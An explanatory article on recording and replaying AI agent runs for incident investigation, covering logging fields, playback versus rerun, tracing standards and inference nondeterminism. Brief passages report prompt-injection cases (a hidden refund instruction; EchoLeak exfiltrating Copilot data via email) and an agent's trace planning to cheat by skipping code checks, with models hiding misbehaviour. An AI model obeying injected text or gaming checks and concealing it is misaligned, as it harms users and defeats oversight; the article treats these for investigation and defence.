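# Logging and Record-Keeping for Replaying AI Agents

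## What does it mean to replay an AI agent?

Replaying an AI agent means going through a recorded run again, usually to find out what happened in it and why. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools or outside services, with little human direction. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. OpenAI released an early consumer agent, Operator, in January 2025. It could order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights through a web browser (Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2025).

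Programmers have long debugged ordinary software by replaying it. They record every input that could vary between runs, such as the time of day or a reply from the network, then run the program again with the recorded inputs so that it repeats the same steps. An agent is harder to replay because it relies on a language model, which can give different answers to the same question.

Suppose a principal tells an agent to buy a particular laptop for at most 1,200 euros. The agent buys it from merchant A for 1,140 euros. The principal later learns that merchant B was offering the same laptop for 1,050 euros at the time. The agent kept to its limit, but the principal paid 90 euros more than necessary. Whether anyone is at fault, and who, depends on how the agent chose A.

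### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a web page or pay for anything by itself. The scaffold is the ordinary program code around the model that assembles its inputs, manages its memory and carries out its requests. Tools are the outside programs and services the scaffold can use, here a search engine, the merchants' pages and a payment service. A request to use one is a tool call. Stored memory is whatever the scaffold keeps from earlier runs, such as a preference the principal once mentioned. The context is everything the model receives as input at one step, including instructions, history, stored memory and tool results.

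*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how these parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The same loop would drive a shopping agent. The scaffold combines the standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's message, and sends them to the model. The model outputs either a tool call or a final answer to the user. If it outputs a tool call, the scaffold carries it out, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model outputs a final answer.

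In the laptop example, the first context contains the instructions, the tool descriptions, perhaps a remembered preference, and the sentence about the laptop. The model outputs a search request. The scaffold runs the search and appends the list of offers to the context. From this longer context, the model outputs a request to open merchant A's page and, some steps later, one for the payment tool to send 1,140 euros.

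Codex sends the whole history again with each request, so the service needs to remember nothing between calls. In an agent built like this, whatever shaped a step was in the context of that step, in the model, or in the settings and chance of sampling, the process that picks each next word. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives this a compact form. A run is a sequence

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y],

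where aₖ is the agent's action at step k, oₖ is the tool's result and y is a score for the outcome. The model draws each action from a probability distribution π(· | sₖ), and sₖ is the exact state from which the agent decides: the system prompt (its standing instructions), the tool descriptions and the full message history. Restoring a situation means restoring sₖ.

Replaying an agent takes more than saving the conversation. In Codex, OpenAI's server adds a system message whose content the scaffold does not control. When a run nears the maximum context length, the scaffold also replaces the history with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted. By the time the shopping agent pays, the list of offers from its first search may remain in the context only as a line in a summary.

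### Why a principal or an auditor would want one

If the principal had sent a human buyer, they could do little more than ask the buyer what happened. The buyer would answer from memory, and might get it wrong or adjust the answer to protect their job. Nobody could show the buyer the same offers again, with only the knowledge the buyer had then, and see what the buyer does.

Economists treat this as a standard difficulty of delegation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Jensen and Meckling's 1976 analysis, in which a principal bears the cost of monitoring a representative, the representative bears the cost of giving assurances, and some loss remains because the two would still have chosen differently. With an AI agent, the information gap arises because the agent acts on material the principal never sees and might have dismissed, such as a vendor's page. Kolt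 doubts that monitoring will close the gap, since agents make decisions that people cannot interpret, at great speed and scale. Replay removes the problem of speed, because an investigator can spend a week examining a purchase that took the agent forty seconds. The number of runs and the opacity of the model remain problems.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists several properties of software that no human representative has: one can run many copies of an AI, erase its memory, inspect its code and observe its behaviour in simulated surroundings. The paper is about game theory, where agents might simulate one another before deciding whether to cooperate, but the same properties are useful to someone investigating an agent's purchase. The investigator can load the context as it stood just before the payment and call the model again. The complaint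 can't influence the model's answer unless someone adds it to that context.

Kovarik and colleagues assume that the simulated copy of an agent cannot tell the simulation from reality, and they acknowledge that this assumption can be problematic. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) adds that simulation may fail to predict an agent with access to randomness the simulator cannot foresee. Language models usually sample their words, so restoring a situation often yields a range of possible actions rather than the one that occurred.

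The principal can also ask the agent why it chose A. The agent's reply is new model output, generated after the event from whatever is then in its context. It may be correct, but it deserves no more automatic trust than the human buyer's recollection.

Payment disputes are already creating demand for better evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a banking conference where panellists discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, since a bank may know how much an agent spent but not what instructions it was given. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google has built a payment protocol for agents that records the information each participant received, for use in a dispute. Such records would help establish what information the laptop's buyer and seller had,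 but not why the agent preferred one offer to another.

### Reading, playback and rerun

People use "replay" for at least three different activities, and its meaning can vary even within a single project. NovaFabric is an open-source recorder for agent runs. One paper on it, *NovaFabric* (2026), describes an "exact" replay that executes the run again with the same model weights, program environment and data. A later report on the same software, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) in *NovaFabric*, describes an "exact" mode that only checks whether a recorded run meets the conditions for repetition, without executing anything.

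An investigator can read the activity log, which records the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, without executing anything. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls this the "forensic" mode, and it is available for every run that NovaFabric has recorded. From the log, the investigator can learn which searches the agent made, which offers came back and whom it paid.

Causes are harder to identify from a log. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to issue the refund, makes the refund call and sends the customer a polite note. The refund call stands out in the log, but the agent had already made the decision in the previous step. Giving the log to another language model does not solve this problem. Shah reports that the best accuracy in identifying the responsible step is about 14% on Who&When,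 a 2025 benchmark for the task.

**Playback.** The scaffold runs again, but it receives recorded answers from the model and the tools instead of live ones, so nothing new is generated. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that does this by recording the input and output at each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next branch. In "full replay", the third call to the model receives the third recorded answer, and so on. If the code makes more or fewer calls than were recorded, the replay stops with an error.

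Playback therefore tests whether the surrounding code behaves as recorded. It could show that the search returned merchant B's offer and that the scaffold then cut it off before the model's next step. It can't reveal anything about the model's own judgement, because the recorded choice of A comes back every time. Chawla and Koul found the same limit with tools. They took six recorded failures, including one in which a trading tool sold about $190,000 of shares on a request for about $1,000, and wrote a repaired version of each faulty tool. A test that played back every answer failed both the broken and the repaired tools, because the repaired code never ran. They solved this by playing back part of the run and running the rest live.

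In a **rerun**, the model runs again on the recorded inputs and may answer differently. Testing whether it would make the same choice again takes more than one attempt. If twenty reruns all end with a purchase from merchant A, the agent had a strong tendency to buy there. If only eleven do, the purchase was close to a coin toss. When another company hosts the model and may have changed it since the original run, Seyedkazemi Ardebili considers a rerun a new experiment rather than a reproduction.

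An investigator replaying an agent must also decide how its tools will respond. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes a rerun in which the agent calls live tools from one in which it gets frozen answers. With live tools, merchant B may have sold out or raised its price, so a different result could come from the market or from the agent. Frozen answers rule out market changes, but the agent may make a new request for which there is no recorded answer. A rerun from the first instruction also samples again every decision before the step under study, which is why Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, play back the recording up to a chosen step and run live only from there. An investigator can also deliberately change an input, such as one tool result, and see how often the outcome changes.

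What counts as "the same" behaviour depends on what one compares. Khatchadourian represents each step as a tool name, its arguments and its result. Two runs may both end with a purchase from A even though only one opened B's page, and comparing the tool names would show this difference. One would need to compare the arguments to see that one run searched for a different version of the laptop, and the results to see that B quoted a different price.

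### Four explanations for one purchase

The agent may never have seen B's offer, either because the search did not return it or because the scaffold dropped it before it reached the model. To tell these apart, an investigator needs both the raw tool results and the context the model received. With only the raw results, the investigator can't tell whether the scaffold dropped the offer or the model saw it and ignored it.

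*It saw the offer and misread it.* The model may have mistaken 1,050 euros for a price before tax, or B's laptop for an older version. The evidence would be the exact text or image of the page and whatever the model wrote before choosing. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that shopping agents did overlook better prices. When one of several otherwise identical listings was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to pick it in more than a quarter of trials, and a 10% discount made such errors much rarer. B's price is about 8% below A's, so this kind of error is possible but not the first thing to suspect, and newer models may well do better. The log may also contain only part of the model's reasoning, because Codex receives it as a summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt.

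*A stored preference ruled B out.* Months earlier, the principal may have complained about a late delivery from B, and the scaffold may have saved a note to avoid that merchant. If so, the agent did what the principal had once asked. The investigator needs the stored memory as it was during the run, ideally with the origin of each entry. The current memory is not enough if someone has since edited the note.

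*The model favoured A.* If B's offer was in the context, the model read it correctly and no rule excluded it, the remaining explanation is that the model responded to how the offers were presented. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such responses in money. They showed models two matched products, added a sentence of sales talk to one, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product offset a price premium of about 13%, and a recommendation by experts offset about 20%. A's price is 8.6% above B's, so with that model either sentence on A's page could explain the purchase. With Claude Sonnet, the same sentences offset less than 2%. Being listed first offset at most 3.2% with the models most sensitive to price, and 14% with GPT-4o mini.

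These figures come from headphones and coffee machines in a bare choice between two options, and most of the models are old, so they cannot be applied to a given shopping agent. They show that a preference worth 90 euros is plausible and that it depends heavily on the model. To test for such a preference, an investigator would rerun the choice many times, with the sales talk removed or the offers in a different order. That requires the full listings, the sampling settings and the same version of the model. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred products in the bottom row of the page in its preview version but the top row in its official release.

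## What has to be recorded for a replay to work?

Debuggers that replay ordinary programs record every input that the program does not itself determine, and recompute the rest. One example is rr, which began at Mozilla as a tool for debugging programs such as Firefox. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that rr records whatever enters the running program from outside, and any chance event inside it, such as the exact moment at which the processor switches between two tasks. When a program reads a file, rr saves the bytes the program received. During replay, rr supplies the saved bytes without opening the file.

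The order in which messages arrive is an input that is easy to miss. The survey *Execution replay and debugging* (Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux, 2000) points out that when several processes exchange messages, this order can matter as well as the content. An agent has the same problem if it queries two merchants at once, because the answers may enter its context in the order they arrive, and some models favour the offer they read first.

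Ronsse and colleagues also argue for leaving the recorder on all the time. If a program behaves differently from run to run, a fault may not recur after someone starts recording. The laptop's buyer may complain weeks after the purchase, when both merchants have changed their prices.

The boundary can lie at different levels. Recording at a lower level preserves more about the original run and leaves less uncertainty, but takes more time and space. For an agent, a practical place for the boundary is around the scaffold. Shah treats the model call as the one input that replay cannot recompute, and so saves its output. An investigator who has the scaffold's code, its starting state and every output from the model and the tools can rebuild each context, even if nobody stored it.

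That is enough for playback. A rerun runs the model again instead of using its recorded outputs, so it also requires the same model version and settings.

### Four conditions for a faithful replay

Luan and colleagues turned the rule into a recorder for systems in which several agents work together. It saves each run as a bundle

S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩.

T is the task, s₀ the starting state and c the configuration. G is a graph of which events depended on which, and O is the order in which they happened. R holds the requests to the model and the tools, with their answers. The recorder needs both G and O because two events that do not depend on each other could have happened in either order. Playing back the bundle reconstructs the original steps if four conditions hold:

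1. *The task, starting state, code and configuration stay fixed.* Suppose the scaffold passed on the first ten offers in May and passes on the first five since an update in June. Replaying the May purchase with the June code would produce a different context.
2. *The scaffold always takes the same next step from the same state, input and answer.* A scaffold that shuffles the offers with an unrecorded random number breaks this condition. The developer can fix that by saving the number, or the seed from which the program computed it.
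3. *The recording includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the agent's state.* A click by the principal on "approve" is an outside input, even though it passes through neither the model nor a merchant's site.
4. *The replay supplies a saved answer only after checking that it belongs to the current request.* The software compares the request's position in the run and its content, ignoring mere differences of format. It also checks a digital fingerprint of each step it has rebuilt.

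If a request does not match, the replay stops instead of searching further along the recording for an answer that fits. Matching by position alone would be riskier, because a changed scaffold might request B's delivery date in its third call and receive the recorded answer about price. The run could then continue for many steps before anyone noticed.

The replay takes the responses of the model and the merchants' sites from the recording, so these conditions don't require either to behave the same way twice. The conditions guarantee nothing about steps that run live afterwards.

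A recorded tool result restores what the agent observed, but it does not repeat the action's effect on the outside world. Suppose the agent put the laptop in merchant A's basket, and an investigator plays back that step from the record and then runs the checkout live. The agent has a message confirming that the laptop is in the basket, but the real basket is empty. If a later live step depends on the action's effect, Luan and colleagues require the investigator either to reset the service and repeat the action safely, or to restore a saved copy of the service's state. Only the shop could restore a saved copy of its own website's state. Replaying a payment also requires a simulated payment tool, because a live payment could buy the principal a second laptop.

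### The run and the record

A log can differ from the run it describes. Khatchadourian writes a run with L tool calls as

τ = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (t_L, a_L, r_L)],

where t, a and r are the tool name, arguments and result of each call. The record is R = C(τ), where C stands for whatever the recorder captures. The laptop purchase might contain (search, "this laptop, 16 GB", 24 offers), then (open page, merchant A, the page's text), then (pay, 1,140 euros to A, a receipt). If C keeps only the tool names, the record is "search, open page, pay". Thousands of other purchases would leave the same one.

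Khatchadourian's own data, from 2,957 runs of agents on two invented financial tasks, including sorting alerts about suspicious transactions, contain several such losses. For example, the logs list a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. The software never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. Anyone who reran those cases at the logged temperature would be testing a different configuration.

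The software also rewrote the logs of cases in which repeated trials had reached different decisions, and left the lists of tool outputs empty, although those are the cases where an investigator would most want them. When the software could not find a valid decision in the model's text, it recorded the last option on the task's list, such as "investigate". The log does not distinguish these entries from decisions the model made.

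An empty field can mean that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it, so a log should explicitly mark missing data. In Khatchadourian's study, one model, Granite 3.3, made no tool calls in any of its 400 runs, so its sequence of tool names agreed perfectly every time. Khatchadourian reports it separately because the agreement isn't evidence of how the model uses tools.

### What belongs in the log

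For each model call, Luan and colleagues save the prompt and the messages in order, the model's configuration, the available tools, the expected format and the response. The prompt includes the developer's standing instructions as well as the principal's request. The whole context matters because the scaffold may have shortened or rearranged the history since the previous call. In principle, one can rebuild the context from the scaffold's code, but a stored copy, or at least a fingerprint, lets one check the result. A company that uses a hosted model can record only what it sends and receives. If the provider adds a message on its own server, as OpenAI does with Codex, only the provider can log it.

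For *stored memory*, saving the notes that were added to the model's context is enough to rerun the model from that point. Testing whether the scaffold picked the right notes requires the whole memory store as it was at the time of the search, and the code that searched it.

The record of a *tool* should include its definition, the arguments and the result before the scaffold trimmed it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, would also record the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping basket, along with any information the tool had for personalising its answers. If merchant B showed a lower price to returning customers, the principal and the agent could have seen different offers at the same moment.

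*Versions and settings* cover the model, the scaffold, the tools, the temperature and any seed. A model's name can be too vague to identify the version used. Luan and colleagues requested "deepseek-v4-flash" throughout their repair experiments, but they note that their records do not confirm which revision produced the responses or which company was running it. This category also includes the state of any random-number generator in the scaffold, and the date and time, since "delivery by Friday" means different things on Monday and Thursday.

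Logs often omit failed attempts. If the payment tool timed out and the scaffold tried again, the log should record both attempts, each with its own identifier. Otherwise a later success can hide an earlier error. The log should also record each approval with the exact text the principal saw. A principal could click yes to either "Approve purchase from A?" or "Approve purchase from A, although B charges 90 euros less?", but only the second approval would show that the principal had been told about the lower price.

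### What each record can reveal

Ezell and colleagues start from the causes of an incident and work back to the records that would help identify them. They adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where accident investigators look for a chain of causes. They consider three kinds of cause. *System factors* come from how developers trained and built the agent. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. This last term describes visible flaws in behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

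One purchase can involve all of these. Training may have left the model easily swayed by sales talk, A's page may have supplied it, and the model may then have given too little weight to the price.

Much of this material is private, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should only keep and show to investigators on request. The table shows where each record falls in that division and what they say it can help identify.

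| Record | Causes it can help identify | In the incident report | Retained for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, scaffold logs | System factors | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete logs |
| User prompts, outside information | Contextual factors | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete logs |
| Reasoning traces, responses, actions, log metadata | All three | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete logs, with times and identifiers |
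| System documents, change logs, program files | System factors | Links to public documents | Training details, change logs, scaffold code |
| Version, seed, temperature, access to the model | All three, mainly through reconstruction | Exact version, non-sensitive settings | Secure access to the same version and program environment |
| Tool information | Contextual factors | Tool, version, possible actions, access requirements | Calls, results, errors, tool state |

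The classification looks too narrow because it links outside information, such as the text of a web page, only to contextual factors. The page is also evidence of cognitive errors, because an investigator has to compare it with the model's reasoning to establish that the model misread a price.

Under this division, the incident report alone will seldom be enough for a replay. It includes the model version and temperature, but probably not the full contexts, which are likely to contain personal details. The retained logs can also have gaps. For example, a browser agent may save a screenshot of each page, but the screenshots may not show whether someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to volunteer such details, as software companies do when a program crashes.

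EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little we can establish without these records. In 2025, researchers found that an attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Ezell and colleagues could conclude from the public accounts that Copilot's scaffold had neither filtered out the malicious text nor stopped the harmful output. They could not determine why, because the scaffold's design was not public. They also had little public information about which emails would trigger the failure, and they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a legitimate request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway.

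That last uncertainty makes it harder to choose a repair. If the model could not tell the attacker's text from the user's, marking the source of each text more clearly might help. If it recognised the attack and complied anyway, clearer marking would probably help less. To find out which happened, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace. They would also want the change logs for Copilot's defences, to judge whether the patch removed the cause.

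### Reasoning traces as evidence

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or an action. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which the trace of one of OpenAI's agents contained a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. Without the trace, an investigator would have had to infer the plan from the agent's actions.

A reasoning trace is limited as evidence of why a model made a choice, because the trace is itself model output and may omit some of what influenced that choice. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that strong training pressure on the trace, such as penalties for writing about cheating, can lead models to hide misbehaviour.

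Suppose the shopping agent wrote that it chose A because A could deliver on Thursday. An investigator can check whether A's page promised Thursday delivery and B's did not, then rerun the choice with equal delivery dates. If the agent still picks A nearly every time, the stated reason did not decide the choice. An explicit plan to do something forbidden is strong evidence that the agent meant to do it, but the absence of a plan is only weak evidence that it didn't.

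### A log of the laptop purchase

Here is a shortened log of the laptop purchase, with invented details. In this version, the agent opened both merchants' pages and had a note about B in its memory.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Versions and settings | Exact model version; scaffold build 212; temperature 1.0; 6 May, 14:02 |
| Instructions | System prompt; tool definitions; request to buy this laptop for at most 1,200 euros |
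| Stored memory | One note, saved in March: "B delivered late" |
| Raw search result | 24 offers, including A at 1,140 euros and B at 1,050 |
| Offers passed to the model | Ten of the 24, including A and B |
| Page of merchant A | Full text, including "Over 10,000 customers chose this laptop" |
| Page of merchant B | Full text, with price, model number and delivery terms |
| Reasoning trace | "A has it in stock and delivers on Thursday." |
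| Approval | Principal confirmed "Merchant A, 1,140 euros" at 14:03 |
| Payment | First attempt timed out; second succeeded |

Removing one record at a time shows what each is needed for. The trace doesn't mention the old complaint, so an investigator needs the *stored memory* to test whether the complaint ruled B out. They can then run the choice twenty times with that memory and twenty times without it.

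Without the record of the *offers passed to the model*, we couldn't rule out that the agent never saw B's price in its list, because only 10 of the 24 offers reached the model. The saved page of merchant B would still show that the model saw the price later, but many agents would have gone straight to A's page and left no such record. The *raw search result* matters less here because B's offer reached the model. It would be essential if B had been missing from the ten.

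The investigator needs merchant B's page to check whether the model misread it, and merchant A's page to test fairly whether the sentence about 10,000 customers changed the choice.

That test also depends on the *versions and settings*. Models differ greatly in how they respond to sales talk, so a rerun with the wrong model could wrongly clear or blame the agent.

Without the *reasoning trace*, the investigator could still test every explanation but would have no lead to start from. The *approval* and the *payment* record help establish who accepted the price and whether the timed-out attempt also charged the card, but they have no bearing on why the agent preferred A.

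### How much space a full log takes

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a token takes four bytes to store, roughly right for English text. The shopping agent calls the model 40 times, and its context grows steadily to 60,000 tokens, with an average of 30,000. Storing the whole context at every call takes

40 × 30,000 × 4 bytes = 4.8 million bytes, or 4.8 MB.

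Most of that is repetition, because each context contains the previous one. If the recorder stores only what each call adds, it keeps the 60,000-token history once:

60,000 × 4 bytes = 240,000 bytes, or 240 KB.

Storing only what each call adds to the context takes one-twentieth as much space. In general, if the context grows steadily to L tokens over n calls, storing it whole for every call takes about nL/2 tokens, while storing only the additions takes L. This saves a factor of about n/2, which is larger for longer runs. A service with a million such purchases a day would store 240 GB of text daily instead of 4.8 TB.

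The shortcut fails when the scaffold replaces the history with a summary, because the new context is no longer the old one plus an addition. The recorder then has to save the new context in full and record additions from there. Ronsse and colleagues describe a similar technique for ordinary programs, in which the recorder saves the program's state at intervals and logs only what happens after each saved state.

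If the agent takes a 500 KB screenshot at each of the 40 steps, the screenshots add 20 MB to the log, more than eighty times the size of the text. Storing the page's text instead saves space, but it doesn't preserve the input of a model that read the screenshot. If the model misread a price because of the layout, a replay from the text could fail to reproduce the error.

### What common tracing formats capture

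Many developers already collect traces, which are timed records of what each part of a program did. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes widely used formats for them. In these formats, a span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assign a requirement level to each field in a span.

The conventions require the type of operation and the provider's name. They also require the requested model, the conversation's identifier, any seed and any error when these apply or are available. They only recommend recording the temperature, the number of tokens, the name of a tool and the name of the model that answered. Recording the requested and answering models separately helps when a general name could refer to several versions. The provider's name is less dependable because the conventions allow it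 to differ from the company that ran the model.

Everything else needed to replay the laptop purchase is opt-in, meaning that someone has to switch on recording for it: the system instructions, the messages sent to the model, its outputs, the tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have similar rules for a whole agent run. The agent's version and identifier should be recorded when available, but instructions and messages are opt-in.

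A default trace of the laptop purchase could show that the agent called one model 40 times, used a search tool and a payment tool, and took 40 seconds. It would not contain the search terms, the offers or the amount paid, so an investigator could not use it to test any of the four explanations for why the agent chose A.

OpenTelemetry's reasons for this default are that prompts and outputs often contain sensitive information and take up a lot of space, that storing them can raise costs and run into legal requirements, and that the engineers who monitor a system's speed may have no good reason to read its users' messages. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, the conventions recommend keeping the content in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference to it in the trace. The conventions also allow messages to be shortened, so a replay could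 work from this content only if the store held the full messages.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a single setting in VS Code Copilot, a programming assistant, that adds full prompts, tool descriptions, arguments and results to the trace. But someone has to turn it on before the run, and a user who only wants to know why the assistant is slow has little reason to do so.

These formats are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* reports that the project's conventions for generative AI are now in a separate repository. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, the current version still records content only if developers opt in, and one of the events that can carry it is not yet available in every programming language. TinyFish notes that the conventions also have no field for a person's approval and no way to link an approval to the action it authorised. A developer who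 wants to record what the laptop's buyer agreed to has to invent a format.

Guidance on audit logs can leave similar gaps. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends a standard set of fields that includes the time, identifiers for the trace, agent and session, the type of operation, the rationale for the decision and the outcome. Such a log is easy to search, and AWS rightly warns against recording only errors. However, the fields do not include the model's full input, and a rationale written by the model has the same weaknesses as a reasoning trace. AWS also advises removing personal information before it reaches the log. If the buyer's delivery address was in the context but was removed from the log, a rerun starts from a different input, and an investigator cannot test whether the agent chose A because B did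 not deliver there.

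## How closely can a recorded run be reproduced?

Playback can repeat a recorded run exactly because every response comes from the recording. In a rerun, the model generates new responses, which can differ even when the context is the same. Some of this variation is deliberate, and a developer can switch it off. The rest comes from the way servers do arithmetic, and it remains even then.

### Sampling

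A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token. With scores z and temperature T, token i has the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the shopping agent is about to name a merchant, and only two tokens have a real chance, "A" with a score of 2 and "B" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks A 73% of the time. At 0.5, it picks A 88% of the time. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

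The draw relies on a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes a random-looking series of numbers from a starting value, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, express the consequence in two lines. Without a fixed generator, the model's output Y is a sample,

Y ~ D(P(· | S)),

where S is the agent's state, P gives the model's probabilities and D is the sampling procedure. If the generator's state R is fixed too, the output is an ordinary function of its inputs:

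Y = D(P(· | S), R).

An exact rerun is therefore still possible with sampling, but the investigator needs R, and the server has to compute the same P again, which is the harder requirement.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Every score in a language model comes from very long sums of this kind.

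A graphics chip (GPU) that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times returns exactly the same result every time, even though its many processor cores may finish their work in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) uses this example to show that the finishing order, which is commonly blamed for differences between runs, is mostly not the cause.

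Rounding varies with the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together to make fuller use of the chip. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide up long sums differently for different batch sizes. With many requests, each core can add up one request's sum from start to finish. With few requests, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so the laptop's buyer could send the same request at noon and at midnight and get different rounding, with nothing in the request to explain it.

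Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

At temperature zero, rounding can change which token is chosen only when two tokens have nearly the same score, but one such change is enough to alter the rest of an answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests one at a time and then again on a server receiving six requests per second. The answers from the two runs typically matched for hundreds of tokens from the start, and some matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, most had almost no further matching stretch, because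 each new token depends on the ones before it.

A rerun can be worded differently and still reach the same result. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. In the laptop example, an agent that clearly preferred A would probably still choose it on a busy server. If A and B scored almost equally, the load could determine which merchant got the order.

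### What repeatable answers cost

The remedy is to make each kernel batch-invariant, meaning that it adds up a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the server took 42 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with these kernels and 26 seconds with the standard ones, though Thinking Machines Lab had done little to make its kernels fast.

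Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, SGLang and vLLM, have since added deterministic modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's mode. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode produced one. SGLang also lets users attach a seed to each request and uses it to generate the randomness in sampling, so the same input and seed give the same output even above temperature zero.

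Gond and colleagues object that such a mode slows down everyone who shares the server. In their test, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the eleven required a deterministic answer. Their own system generates tokens at normal speed, then recomputes them in groups of fixed size so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the server resumes from the last match. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't require repeatability skip the check.

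Making only selected requests deterministic is less attractive when repeatability is needed for a later dispute, because the company running the agent would have to choose the requests beforehand, for example those that lead up to a payment. The laptop's buyer complains weeks after the purchase, when it is too late to make the original answer repeatable. Rerunning the request on a deterministic server would give the same answer every time, but possibly not the one the agent got in May.

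Deterministic inference is getting faster. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that much of the variation enters when the server chooses among them. Their system makes these choices in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, while existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the ordinary kernels and pads the batches to the same shape each time.

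A deterministic mode may also fail to produce identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a strict definition of determinism. Two requests with the same model, set-up, prompt and generator state must get identical scores, down to the last bit, at every position. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two sets of kernels. Three of the four combinations passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed at least some comparisons in every category with Gemma 3 4B. These differences in score did not necessarily change any word of the output.

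In one of those categories, which resembles what an investigator does, Qin and colleagues had a model write an answer, then gave the same text back to it as input and compared the scores at each position. Servers read input in large blocks but write output one token at a time, and the two processes can group the same sums differently. With Llama, one SGLang combination matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons. An agent's context contains plenty of text that the model wrote in earlier steps, so when an investigator loads that context into the model, the scores can differ from the original ones even on a server that handles batches consistently. The system Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes.

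*IsoMoE* (2026) points out that the number and type of GPUs can also change the output, because different hardware rounds intermediate results differently. An exact rerun therefore needs the same model, the same serving software and settings, and the same kind of hardware.

### What hosted services offer

A company can control all of this if it runs a downloaded model on its own machines, but very little of it if it buys answers from a provider. OpenAI's 2023 documentation describes a seed setting with which it makes a "best effort" to sample deterministically. Each response also came with a fingerprint of the server's configuration. If the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all matched, the outputs would "mostly" be identical. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, warns that some variation is still not uncommon even when these all match, and that longer responses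 generally vary more.

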